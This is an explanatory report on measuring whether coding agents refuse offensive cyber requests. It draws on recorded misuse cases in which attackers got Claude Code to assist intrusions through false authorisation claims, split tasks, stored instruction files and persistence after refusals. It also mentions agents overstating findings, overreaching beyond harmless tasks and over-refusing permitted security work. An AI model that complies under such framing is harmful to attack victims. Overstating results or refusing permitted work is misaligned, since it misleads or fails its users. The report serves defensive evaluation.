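# Testing whether coding agents refuse offensive cyber work, and whether refusals hold under persistent instructions

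## How coding agents receive instructions and learn to refuse

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read files, write code and run commands over many steps. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot coding agent. Programmers use them to fix bugs and write tests. The same skills can be used to break into other people's systems, so the companies that build the models train them to refuse to help with cyberattacks. Attackers have still gotten agents to help by claiming a legitimate purpose and by storing instructions that the agent reads in every session. A test that consists of one request, with no stated purpose or stored instructions, does not cover either method.

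Much of what the model reads comes from the harness, the software around the model that supplies its tools, system prompt and stored instructions, and runs its commands. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) observes that people commonly evaluate coding agents as models but deploy them as systems. Jarmak is writing about reliability, but the point also applies to refusal. The same model may refuse different requests in different harnesses, or in the same harness with different stored instructions.

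### The agent loop

A language model only produces text, and the harness turns some of that text into action. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* illustrates this cycle with a harmless request to fix the failing tests in auth.ts. The harness sends the model the request, along with the system prompt (standing text about the agent's role and rules), descriptions of the available tools and the conversation so far. The model responds with a tool call, which is a structured request to run the test suite. The harness runs the suite and returns the output, which shows three failures. On the next turn, the model uses tools to read the source file and its test file. It then edits the source and runs the tests again, and all three pass. Finally, it writes a short report with no tool call, and the loop ends.

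A larger job can chain dozens of tool calls, and the model uses each result to choose the next step, so it can refuse at any point. It may decline on the first turn, stop when a file reveals the purpose of the work, or object after finishing most of the job. The developer can also cap the number of turns (there is no cap by default). In the example, a cap of two would have stopped the run before the edit. A tester who sets a low cap will get some runs in which the agent neither refused nor finished, and needs a rule for scoring them.

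Some tool calls never run because the harness or the user denies permission. The model then receives a rejection message instead of a result. According to Anthropic, it typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. In a log this can look like a refusal, even though the model attempted the call and the harness or the user blocked it.

### Where instructions come from

The model usually receives text from several authors before its first step. The table lists the main sources in Claude Code. A persistent instruction is any text that the harness reloads every session or turn.

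| Source | Who can write to it | Does it return in a later session? |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The harness's provider; the user can append text at launch | Yes, but the user has to supply any appended text again |
| User message | The person or program running the agent | No, unless the user resumes the old session |
| Organisation-wide instruction file | The organisation's administrators | Yes, and individual users cannot exclude it |
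| Personal instruction file | The user | Yes, in every project |
| Project instruction file | Anyone whose changes enter the project | Yes, for everyone who runs the agent there |
| Skills (packaged instructions for one kind of task) | The user, the project team or the author of an add-on | The description, as a rule; the full text only on use |
| Saved memory | The model; the user can edit or delete it | Yes, up to a size limit |
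| Tool results | Whoever wrote the file, web page or program output | No, unless the agent saves the content somewhere that persists |

The instruction files are plain text, usually named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, Claude Code joins the files from the broadest scope to the most specific, so a project's instructions appear after the user's personal ones. It delivers them as a user message after the system prompt. None of the files overrides another, and if two rules conflict, the model may pick one arbitrarily. Anthropic calls this material "context, not enforced configuration" and doesn't guarantee strict compliance. A line that forbids an activity or claims permission for it therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will refuse or comply, so testers need to measure how much the line changes the model's behavior.

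Codex works similarly. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, before doing any work it reads the user's global file, then at most one file per directory from the project's root down to the working directory. Text from files nearer the working directory takes precedence because it comes later in the combined prompt. Codex rebuilds these combined instructions on every run and, by default, stops adding files when they reach 32 KiB. Both products load skills more sparingly. According to OpenAI's *Customization*, the agent can see at least a skill's metadata, while Claude Code normally loads the full content only when the agent uses the skill.

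Instructions can also be lost within a long session. A model can hold only so much text at once (its context window), and when that fills up, the harness replaces the conversation with a summary, a step called compaction. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may disappear during compaction and advises users to put lasting rules in CLAUDE.md. Anthropic's guide to the context window adds that most of the startup content reloads automatically, and Claude Code rereads the CLAUDE.md at the project's root from disk. If a user tells the agent in chat that a system's owner has approved the work, the summary may therefore omit that claim, but the agent would still receive it in full if it were written in the project file.

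Saved memory differs from instruction files because the model writes it. By default, Claude Code keeps notes on the user's role and expertise, corrections, current work and where to find outside information. At the start of each conversation, it loads the first 200 lines or 25 KB of the index, whichever comes first. The agent could therefore save a false statement about someone's job and load it a week later as one of its own notes, even if nobody had written an instruction file. Anthropic's documentation does not discuss that case, but it follows from how the memory works. It also means that memory left over from one test run can affect the next.

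More people can write project files than any other kind of instruction, and many products now read the same files, so one file can reach several companies' agents. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now supports AGENTS.md custom instructions* (2025) lists CLAUDE.md and GEMINI.md among the other formats its agent accepts. Claude Code began reading AGENTS.md on 18 September 2026, in projects that have no CLAUDE.md, according to Anthropic's changelog (2026).

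*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) checked 22,854 popular and recently active GitHub projects in October 2026 and found an instruction file, AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, at the root of 26.3% of them. Among the 89 projects with the most stars, the share was 59.6%. The median project with such a file had 818 words of instructions. Authorship is often mixed, as 41.7% of the instruction sets had at least one commit carrying a coding agent's signature, and in 1.6% a development tool had inserted a block of its own. The paper also estimates that 74.0% of the directives give no reason. Language models did the annotation and one person checked a small sample, so that figure is not reliable to the decimal place. If it is even roughly right, unexplained orders are normal in instruction files, and the lack of a reason is little ground for treating one as suspicious.

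### Refusal training and the protections around it

Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. After a model has learned to predict text, its developers train it further on examples of good answers or by rewarding the answers a grader prefers. The training includes requests for attacks, which the model should decline, and ordinary security work, which it should help with. Dual-use requests are harder to handle because the same task can serve defense or attack. For example, defenders and attackers both scan networks, and they may use identical commands.

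The training gives the model a tendency to refuse some requests, stored in its weights, rather than a list of forbidden acts that a program checks. The model may decline a request in one run and accept it in the next, because its output usually involves some chance. It also responds to everything in its context, and it normally has no independent way to confirm who is typing or whether a target's owner has agreed to the work. It receives a claimed purpose, a note in memory and a rule in AGENTS.md as text alongside the request. False framing (an untrue account of who is asking, why, or with whose permission) and persistent instructions might therefore get the model to accept requests it would otherwise refuse.

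Besides training models to refuse, providers can use misuse classifiers, account bans and access rules. A misuse classifier reads the request, the reply or both, and estimates whether they belong to a forbidden category. The provider can then block the exchange regardless of how the model would have answered. Providers can base an account ban on weeks of activity across many sessions, which the model never sees together. But a ban usually comes after some of the work is done, and it doesn't change how the model behaves towards the next customer. Access rules determine who may use a capability at all. All three safeguards work only when users reach the model through the provider. If someone downloads a model's weights and runs them privately, only the refusal training remains, and further training can weaken it.

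These layers appear in Anthropic's changelog, which mentions a "cyber safeguard block" and an accompanying sentence about a Cyber Verification Program. Other entries show why a tester must find out which layer acted. Since 30 October 2026, Claude Code has retried flagged requests on another model when an organisation restricts its allowed models in certain ways. Those requests previously ended in a refusal. A week later, Anthropic changed the message the main agent receives when safeguards stop a subagent, a helper assigned part of the job. The main agent's instructions are now to retry with a narrower prompt or inform the user, rather than do the work itself. A transcript from such a session could contain a block, a retry and a completed task, so a tester who recorded only a refusal would miss the other two events.

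Claude Code has a further classifier for its "auto" permission mode. Anthropic explains that it reviews most of the agent's actions and blocks risky ones without asking the user. It is part of a set of controls over what the agent may do unprompted, and the user chooses among the modes. The classifier helps protect users' files but is weak protection against a user who is an attacker. It may still stop a harmful command, and testers should log those blocks separately because the classifier is easy to mistake for a misuse filter.

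### Three failures that look alike in a log

Suppose an agent has attacked a server it should have left alone. This could happen in three situations that would need different remedies, even if the agent ran the same commands in each.

The agent may have helped a malicious user, meaning someone who controls the agent and wants the harmful result. That user asked for the attack in a message or in a persistent instruction (a "user-written instruction"), and the agent should have refused. Refusal tests mainly check for this failure.

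The agent may instead have obeyed a planted instruction. An outsider places this in material the agent will read, such as a web page or a contributed file, while the user has asked for something innocent. The agent should then ignore the planted instruction and carry on with the user's task. Both failures can happen through the project instruction file. An outsider who gets a change accepted into a shared AGENTS.md has text that loads at the start of other people's sessions, in the same place a malicious user would put their own instructions.

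Defences against planted instructions mostly work by separating what the user wrote from text that came from elsewhere. Claude Code asks for approval the first time a project's instruction file imports text from outside the working directory. It ordinarily trusts imports in the user's personal configuration files without asking because, Anthropic explains, the user wrote them. In September 2026 Anthropic also began labelling the output of subagents, so that text inside it cannot pass as the session's own instructions. These measures help honest users but do little about a dishonest user, whose instructions are authentic. An agent could pass every test of planted instructions and still follow whatever instructions its owner puts in CLAUDE.md.

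In the remaining case, nobody asked for the attack. For example, an agent told to repair a test suite might change settings on a shared server to make the tests pass. Training agents to refuse harmful requests does little to prevent this, because the request was harmless. Tests for this kind of overreach need harmless tasks and a record of what the agent accessed or changed, and their results should not count toward a refusal score.

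### Refusal rate, attack success rate and over-refusal

Published results often include three measures. The refusal rate is the share of harmful test runs in which the agent declines. The attack success rate is the share of test runs in which the harmful outcome defined by the test occurs. Over-refusal means declining a request that the policy permits, so its rate is measured on a separate set of runs with permitted tasks. The figures below are invented examples for three agents, each tested on 100 harmful and 100 permitted runs with no outside safeguards switched on.

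| Agent | Refusal rate (harmful runs) | Attack success rate (harmful runs) | Over-refusal rate (permitted runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| B | 80% | 12% | 5% |
| C | 40% | 5% | 2% |

Agent A has a perfect refusal rate and a perfect attack success rate, but it is useless because it declines everything, including a request to fix a login test. A provider who reports only the results of harmful runs cannot rule out that its agent is drifting towards A, so permitted runs belong in every test. These runs need a written policy on what is permitted, because without one nobody can say whether declining to scan a network was correct or an over-refusal.

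Agents B and C are harder to rank. C lets fewer attacks succeed, yet it went along with 60 harmful requests against B's 20. If a refused run never also counts as a successful attack, the measures are linked by

attack success rate = (1 − refusal rate) × success rate among the runs not refused.

The attack success rate is 0.20 × 0.60 = 12% for B and 0.60 × 0.083, or about 5%, for C. C's rate is low because it failed at most of what it attempted. If C had B's skill and refused as often as it does now, its attack success rate would be 0.60 × 0.60 = 36%. A weak model's low attack success rate may therefore rise with the next upgrade.

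Scoring can go wrong when an agent completes the harmful step on turn 20, then apologises and declines on turn 21. If the tester counts that run as both a refusal and a successful attack, the equation no longer holds. A tester who reads only the final message will miss the attack.

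## Choosing test conditions from recorded misuse

A tester could ask an agent for help with an attack in many ways, and recorded misuse narrows these to methods that attackers reportedly used against real targets. To turn an incident into a test condition, the tester lists the things the attacker controlled, such as the reason they gave or where they stored their instructions, and keeps only the general class of each. For example, "the user claims to be doing authorised security work" is specific enough to build a condition. The tester then writes new wording for the claim and runs the agent against an isolated practice system, so the test uses none of the attacker's own text, tools or targets.

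### Two cases from 2025

Anthropic uses the label GTG, for Generative Threat Group, for the attackers it tracks. GTG-2002 was a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from organisations and threatened to publish it unless they paid. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025), the operation potentially affected at least 17 organisations within a month, including healthcare providers and emergency services. Some ransom demands exceeded $500,000.

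The criminal wrote operating instructions and kept them in a CLAUDE.md file. They included a false claim that the user tested networks under official support contracts, along with attack methods and priorities for choosing targets. Anthropic describes the file as only a guide to the user's preferences and says that Claude Code still made tactical and strategic decisions, such as which data to take.

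Anthropic also published simulated versions of documents from the case, including a session summary that lists the user's aims, such as breaking into company systems and making money from the access. If the simulation is faithful, the agent continued even though its context contained both the cover story and plain evidence against it. Some test runs should therefore include material that contradicts the user's claim.

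Anthropic detected the GTG-1002 campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports about 30 targets and a handful of successful intrusions. The operators claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and told Claude that it was helping with defensive tests. Their software divided each attack into technical tasks that looked legitimate in isolation and assigned them to separate Claude subagents.

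In a blog post with the same title, Anthropic instead says the attackers told Claude that *it* was an employee of a security firm. A false claim about the user and a false role for the model are separate test conditions, and a model may respond to them differently.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes reported credentials that did not work. A tester should therefore check the practice system for signs of a successful attack and ignore the agent's claim of success.

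Refusal training did not stop this campaign. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, testified under oath in December 2025 that the company detected it within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity. In his written statement, printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), he added that one of Anthropic's monitoring systems triggered a human investigation.

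### Doubts about GTG-1002

Many security researchers were unconvinced. Their main complaint was that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that let other organisations check whether the same people attacked them. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (Murray, 2025) makes this point and notes the low success rate. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), the security specialist Dan Tentler asked why models would obey attackers so readily when everyone else gets stonewalling and hallucinations. Some critics also suspected Anthropic of having an ulterior motive. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accusing Anthropic of using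 dubious studies to get open-source models regulated out of existence.

In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with organisations that have information-sharing agreements with it. He also conceded that people had built the attack framework, which was the hardest part, and that they reviewed Claude's output between steps. His reply answers part of the criticism about autonomy, but the public still cannot check the evidence. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, wrote on LinkedIn that defenders would need specifics such as prompts, code samples and failures.

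These critics mostly dispute how much Claude did and how much it helped. They did not specifically contest the claim that the attackers posed as security professionals and split up the work, though nobody outside Anthropic has publicly confirmed it. That is enough for test design, because a condition has to be plausible and safe to reproduce, and testers will find out if the method doesn't work. When Murray plainly asked Claude Code for a program he could use for hacking, it bluntly refused. This was a single attempt, but it illustrates that testers can learn little from a plain request about how Claude behaves under the conditions Anthropic described.

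### Longer campaigns and stored workflows in 2026

Check Point Research says a single operator compromised nine Mexican government agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. The breach left better evidence than GTG-1002 did. Check Point's *AI Threat Landscape Digest* (2026) contrasts the forensic record recovered from the breach with GTG-1002, which was visible only through Anthropic's own monitoring.

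According to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), Claude objected at one point that wanting to conceal the activity did not fit a legitimate bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. The attacker then stopped arguing and supplied a detailed written playbook. Gambit Security, which investigated the breach, said this got past the refusal. A test that ended at the first objection would have recorded a successful refusal.

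The cyber cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) date from December 2025 to August 2026. One group, GTG-20006, conducted espionage against more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic says its attribution is consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group. Claude Code skills drove the group's workflows, and the human operator stepped in mainly to refine those skills. GTG-2002's earlier file also held a cover story and methods, but GTG-20006 kept revising its instructions, as programmers maintain software. A tester who never revises an instruction is simulating a less persistent attacker.

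GTG-10007, a group of Chinese-speaking operators, targeted roughly 50 organisations. The group saved its target lists, stolen credentials, progress and standing instructions between sessions, so each new session could resume in the middle of a campaign. A lead agent also divided work among many subagents, whereas in GTG-1002, according to Anthropic, the attackers' software had done this.

Anthropic also found that people running influence operations reused files of doctrine almost verbatim across hundreds of sessions. The company says such operations increasingly rely on persistent memory files instead of individual prompts. These cases don't show whether an agent will refuse a cyberattack, but they make it less likely that only a few hackers use stored instructions.

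### The conditions to vary

The cases suggest five conditions. The middle columns give a simple setting for comparison and a setting based on what attackers did.

| Condition | Simple setting | Setting based on the cases | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed purpose | The user gives no reason | The user falsely claims authorised or defensive work | GTG-2002, GTG-1002, Mexico |
| Splitting of the task | One request covers the whole job | Several requests each cover a plausible piece | GTG-1002, GTG-10007 |
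| Persistence | All instructions are in the current message | Instructions or campaign state return from a file, skill or memory | GTG-2002, GTG-20006, GTG-10007 |
| Tool access | The model can only write text | The agent can run commands and use security tools in a practice network | All of these cases |
| Session length | The test stops after one reply | Work continues for many turns and resumes in later sessions | GTG-1002, GTG-10007, Mexico |

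Tests that vary the user's claimed purpose need at least one comparison besides runs that state no purpose. Honest security testers also say they have permission, so some of the permitted runs should include the same claim where it is true. Runs with an openly criminal purpose are also useful because they show whether the agent refuses the task when it has no excuse to accept it. With controlled runs, researchers can measure how much a false claim changes the refusal rate, which they can't do from incident reports.

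When a job is split into pieces, the tester should score the combined result, because a refusal rate per request can badly misstate the risk from the complete job. Suppose a job needs ten pieces and the agent refuses each with a probability of 10%, independently of the others. The chance that it accepts all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If the user may retry each refused piece once, with the same odds, the chance rises to 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. These figures are invented, and real refusals are unlikely to be independent, since a model that has objected once has the objection in its context. The tester should also record who split the job. A user can hide the overall aim from every agent, but a lead agent that divides up the work may have seen the whole plan and had a chance to refuse it.

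To measure the effect of persistence, testers should put the same wording first in the user's message and then in an instruction file, a skill or saved memory. If the stored version is also longer or more persuasive, they can't tell whether its location or its content changed the result. Saved campaign state needs separate runs because it presents the work as already under way, which a standing instruction need not do. An agent might continue a job that it would have declined to start.

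GTG-1002 relied mostly on standard open-source security tools, connected to Claude through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking models to outside software. A text-only test leaves out the point at which the agent must decide whether to run a command. Tool access also includes the harness's permission settings. In the simulated GTG-2002 documents, the user had turned off confirmations, while in GTG-1002 the models still asked for approval before certain steps, according to Graham's statement to the House Committee on Homeland Security. The tester needs a fixed rule for answering such requests, because results will not be comparable if one tester approves everything and another hesitates.

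The Mexican case is a rough guide to session length. Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions* reports 1,088 prompts and 5,317 commands over 34 sessions, an average of 32 prompts and 156 commands per session. A test capped at 20 tool calls would cover only a small part of such a session. Tests should also let the simulated user respond to a refusal a set number of times, because the attacker in this case kept trying after the first refusal.

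Five conditions with two settings each give 2⁵ = 32 combinations, although some make little sense, such as splitting a job into several requests in a session that stops after one. The tester can start with seven setups: one with every condition at its simple setting, five that each change one condition, and one that changes all five. With ten tasks and ten runs per task, that takes 700 runs instead of 3,200. If changing all five conditions produces far more attacks than changing any one, the tester can then try pairs, such as a false claim placed in an instruction file. Because the simple settings allow only one request, the tester may have to lengthen the session slightly to test splitting and include a matching unsplit run.

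Language would be a reasonable test condition to add. GTG-2002's instructions called for Russian, and Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* relays Gambit's finding that the attacker wrote prompts in Spanish. An English-only test would not show whether the agent refuses as often in those languages.

### Why incident counts are not refusal rates

The agent helped in every case above, which is partly why these cases were recorded. Nobody has published how many similar requests the same models declined. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable and novel, and says they "aren't typical misuse". An outside firm found the Mexican breach, but it also studied a successful attack. Several conditions occurred together, so it is impossible to tell from the reports whether the agent helped because of the cover story, the stored instructions or the attackers' persistence.

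For cases that a provider discloses, the arithmetic is roughly

published cases = attempts × share not refused or blocked × share detected × share published.

Two models can have the same number of published misuse cases even if an attempt on one is ten times as likely to get through. In a hypothetical example, one model receives 1,000 attempts and stops 90% of them, and the other receives 10,000 and stops 99%, so 100 attacks get through on each. If the provider detects a fifth of those attacks and publishes a quarter of the ones it detects, each model has five published cases.

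The same problem affects a reassuring result in Anthropic's September report. The company found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models, and every cyber case involved Haiku, Sonnet or Opus. It says that safeguards greatly reduce the ability to perform harmful cyber tasks. The safeguards may well explain some of the result, but few attempts or poor detection would also produce a count of zero.

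The restricted-access explanation has direct support for Mythos. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) reported in late April that Anthropic had held off on publicly releasing Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. Attackers did want unreleased models. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal in the September report, tried more than a dozen ways to reach a pre-release Claude model. All of them failed, so the case doesn't show whether the model would have refused. Timing could also matter. A model released in June would have been available for less than half of the period the report covers, and attackers with working setups on older models may have had little reason to switch.

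Undetected use is harder to assess. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used models, including Mythos Preview, outside their assigned work. This access remained possible for several weeks, and Anthropic confirmed the problem after an outside tip. The article does not describe a cyberattack, but it shows that unauthorised use of Mythos could escape notice for a time. According to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, an incident in Anthropic's own evaluations went undetected for about three months. This is weaker evidence about undetected use, because monitoring internal tests differs from monitoring customers.

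Restricted access explains the absence of recorded misuse cases for Mythos at least as well as safeguards do. Anthropic could help distinguish the two explanations by publishing, for each model, how many harmful attempts it saw, how much the model was used, and whether the model refused or an outside safeguard intervened. Many blocked attempts would support Anthropic's explanation, that safeguards prevented misuse, while very few attempts would point to access or timing. These figures would leave out attacks that Anthropic missed, so it would also need to run known harmful test sessions through its monitoring and report what share it caught.

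## Running the basic refusal test in a coding agent

Incident reports leave out the requests that an agent declined, so measuring a refusal rate requires a controlled test. The simplest version gives the agent its real tools and a fixed set of harmful and permitted requests, then counts each type of response. One of the clearest published examples is in Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), the report on capabilities and safety published with the model.

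Anthropic used 61 prompts that violate its usage policy and 61 that the policy permits. It ran each prompt ten times in Claude Code, for a total of 1,220 runs, then reported how often the model refused the violating prompts and how often it succeeded on the permitted ones.

### Writing the prompts

The malicious prompts include requests for malware, for code that floods a website with traffic until it fails (a DDoS attack), and for software that monitors people without their consent. The permitted prompts, which are also sensitive, ask the agent to run network reconnaissance tools, test websites for vulnerabilities or analyse the output of a penetration test (an authorised attempt to break into a system). A tester would learn little from prompts about fixing a typo, because even an overcautious agent would probably accept them.

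The right label for a prompt can depend on the account as well as the request. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI trained its flagship model with a second, stricter refusal boundary for accounts it considers higher-risk. This boundary rules out most of the dual-use work that the standard one allows, so running a network scan could be correct on a standard account but a failure on a higher-risk one.

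It also helps to write prompts in pairs that share most of their vocabulary. For example, one prompt could ask for a program that monitors a company's own servers, and the other for a program that secretly monitors a spouse's phone. Without such pairs, a model could score well by refusing whenever a prompt contains an alarming word. Anthropic's two groups of prompts are the same size, but the company doesn't say whether it paired them this way.

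The prompts should resemble real work, partly because models sometimes recognise a test. OpenAI simulated GPT-6 Astra working on tasks that its employees had given to Codex. In 8.83% of the runs, the model's reasoning showed awareness that the task might be an evaluation, compared with 0.75% in the original traffic, which came from several models. Those tasks did not test refusal, but a model that treats a malicious prompt as a test might refuse it more often than it would refuse the same prompt from a customer, which would make the published refusal rate too high.

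### Setting up and repeating the runs

Anthropic gave each model the standard Claude Code tools and system prompt, without the additional safeguards the released product may have. The test therefore measures the model together with its system prompt, which can affect refusals. On claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, safety instructions in the system prompt further improved how the model handled harmful requests.

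Each run should start from a fresh copy of the practice environment, because leftover files or saved memory would make later runs depend on earlier ones. The tester should also record the model version, the permission settings, any cap on turns and whether the model reasons at length before acting (extended reasoning). Anthropic doesn't say whether extended reasoning was on for the Claude Code test, but it says the Opus and Sonnet scores in a separate test of harmful computer use are averages of runs with and without it.

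### Grading the runs

The grader can be a person or another model, but it needs the whole log, including the agent's actions. OpenAI designed its general tests of harmful agent requests this way. The grader also needs a rule for scoring partial help, such as when an agent builds most of a harmful program but declines to finish it. Anthropic publishes no such rule for the Claude Code test and does not identify the grader, although it names a Claude model as the grader in its test of political even-handedness.

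Small grading errors matter at these refusal rates. If a grader wrongly marks 3% of refusals as help and makes no other mistakes, a model that refused 91.8% of malicious runs would score about 89%. That error is nearly as large as the difference between the highest and lowest refusal rates in Anthropic's table. To check for it, two people could grade a random sample without knowing which model produced each run, and the tester could publish how often they disagreed with the main grader.

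Testers should also account for every run. Opus 5 refused 89.00% of malicious runs and succeeded on 99.82% of permitted ones, but neither figure matches a whole number of runs out of 610. The closest counts, 543 refusals and 609 successes, would give 89.02% and 99.84%. The published 99.82% does match 549 out of 550. Anthropic may have excluded some runs or averaged them differently, but it doesn't explain which. Excluding runs in which the software crashed would probably do little harm, but excluding malicious runs in which the agent worked until it ran out of time would inflate the refusal rate.

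### The trade-off between refusing and helping

Anthropic reports results for four Claude models, listed here from the lowest refusal rate to the highest:

| Model | Malicious runs refused | Permitted runs completed successfully |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 89.00% | 99.82% |
| Opus 4.8 | 89.42% | 99.82% |
| Mythos 5 | 90.25% | 99.64% |
| Sonnet 5 | 92.37% | 91.55% |

Anthropic doesn't publish an attack success rate for this test, so readers can't tell how often Opus 5 produced something that works in the malicious runs it didn't refuse. An agent can also fail a permitted task because it lacks the skill, so Sonnet 5's 8.45% failure rate is an upper limit on its over-refusal rate. Refusals probably explain much of it, since Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 over-refused more than Sonnet 4.6 in its Claude Code tests.

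Sonnet 5 refused more malicious requests than any other model tested, but it also completed the fewest permitted ones. If all 610 runs in each group counted, Sonnet 5 went along with about 47 malicious requests and failed to complete about 52 permitted ones, while Opus 5 went along with about 67 and failed to complete about one. This trade-off arises whenever a model can't perfectly distinguish malicious requests from permitted ones. Training a model to refuse at weaker signs of harm will stop more attacks, but also more honest work that looks similar. Training it to tell the two apart more accurately can improve both scores.

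A test with equal numbers of malicious and permitted prompts understates how many permitted tasks a cautious model fails for each malicious request it refuses, because honest security requests probably far outnumber malicious ones in normal use. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 security requests are malicious and that the rates in the table hold. Opus 5 would accept 11 malicious requests and fail about 180 permitted ones, while Sonnet 5 would accept about 8 and fail about 8,440. Sonnet 5 would therefore fail roughly 2,450 more permitted requests for each additional malicious one it refuses. The real number should be lower, since most honest requests are less sensitive than the ones in the test. The extra refusals would still not be worthwhile if the attacker only wanted a simple script that is easy to find elsewhere, but they might be if the attack could disable a hospital.

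Three of the four models completed more than 99.6% of the permitted runs. This is good for defenders but leaves almost no room to detect further improvement, so the test needs harder permitted prompts. Anthropic's computer-use test has a bigger gap because it reports no permitted tasks. Anthropic gave the models 112 harmful tasks involving surveillance, harmful content and large-scale abuse. Opus 5 refused 93.75% and Sonnet 5 refused 84.68%, the reverse of their order in Claude Code. Opus 5 may have become better at recognising harm on those tasks, or it may decline more of everything.

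### Earlier and later Claude models

The test has changed over time. In February 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 listed "Agentic coding" and "Malicious use of Claude Code" as separate tests. By May, Anthropic listed the Claude Code test alongside tests for computer use and influence campaigns, and that part of the system card no longer included the separate coding test.

Some earlier tests added a reminder to check files for malware. *Claude Code*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's results, includes scores with and without it. With the reminder, Sonnet 4.6 refused 80.94% of malicious requests and completed 97.47% of dual-use and benign ones. Without it, Claude Mythos Preview refused 96.72% of malicious requests and completed 92.75% of the others. Comparing these results doesn't show how much the reminder helped Sonnet 4.6, because the models were different too.

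A tester could find out by running one model both ways on the same prompts. The permitted prompts would be especially important, because an instruction to look for malware might lead an agent to decline legitimate analysis of a suspicious file. The Opus 5 card mentions the Claude Code system prompt but no separate reminder.

Later models did not steadily become stricter. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also over-refused more. Anthropic then placed Mythos 5 between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on its coding and computer-use safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports that the model completed permitted security tasks at the highest rate of the models evaluated and refused malicious ones at the lowest rate.

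Only scores from the same table are safely comparable, and only if each model had the same reminders. Anthropic warns that its scores for earlier models differ from those in previous cards because it updated the evaluation. The scores of 96.72% for Mythos Preview and 89.00% for Opus 5 therefore don't show that refusals fell between the two models.

Customers may also encounter refusals that this test leaves out. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic temporarily chose a wider safety margin against jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's restrictions) while it works to reduce false alarms from its classifiers. Anthropic's *Announcements* lists the latest releases, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, under 9 November 2026. Goel reports in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* that the company claims Fable 5.2's cyber safeguards are as robust as the previous version's and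 cause fewer unnecessary blocks. That claim is about safeguards outside the model, so it can't be compared with the Claude Code scores, which Anthropic measured without those safeguards.

### How precise the 89% is

Anthropic gives no margin of error for the Claude Code results. If all 610 malicious runs were independent, the usual approximation would be

95% margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 1.96 × √(0.89 × 0.11/610) ≈ 2.5 percentage points.

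But ten runs of one prompt are not ten different prompts. If the model always gives the same response to a given prompt, the last nine runs add no information, and n is effectively 61. The margin is then about 8 points. Most cases will lie somewhere between these extremes. With m runs per prompt and a correlation of ρ between runs of the same prompt, the effective number of runs is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

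With ten runs per prompt and a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same prompt, 610 runs give about as much information as 111 independent runs, and the margin of error is close to 6 percentage points.

These wider margins apply when estimating how the model would handle other malicious prompts of the same kind. For the 61 prompts themselves, more runs reduce the uncertainty, and there would be none if the model responded to each prompt the same way every time. Most readers want the broader estimate because attackers won't limit themselves to Anthropic's list.

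Sonnet 5's refusal rate was 3.4 points higher than Opus 5's. If all runs are independent, the 95% margin on that difference is about 3.3 points, so the difference is just large enough to distinguish from chance. If runs of the same prompt always agree, the margin grows to about 10 points, and the difference is very weak evidence that the models differ. The 8.3-point difference on permitted tasks is stronger evidence because it slightly exceeds even the worst-case margin of about 7 points, although the approximation is rough when rates are this close to 100%. Every model in the table presumably faced the same prompts, so Anthropic could compare them more precisely by matching the results prompt by prompt.

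### What happens when an attacker tries again

An average refusal rate of 89% could also describe very different risks from a persistent attacker. If every malicious prompt has an 11% chance of getting help on each attempt, independently of earlier attempts, an attacker who tries the same prompt in ten fresh sessions has about a 69% chance (1 − 0.89¹⁰) of getting help at least once. If instead seven of the 61 prompts always get help and the other 54 never do, the average is nearly the same, but retrying a prompt doesn't improve the attacker's chances.

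The table adds an intermediate case in which three prompts always get help and the other 58 get it 6.4% of the time.

| Pattern of failures | Average refusal rate | Approximate 95% margin | Prompts that get help at least once in ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt fails 11% of the time | 89% | 2.5 points | 69% |
| Three always fail and the rest fail occasionally | 89% | 5.4 points | 51% |
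| Seven always fail and the rest never do | 89% | 8 points | 11% |

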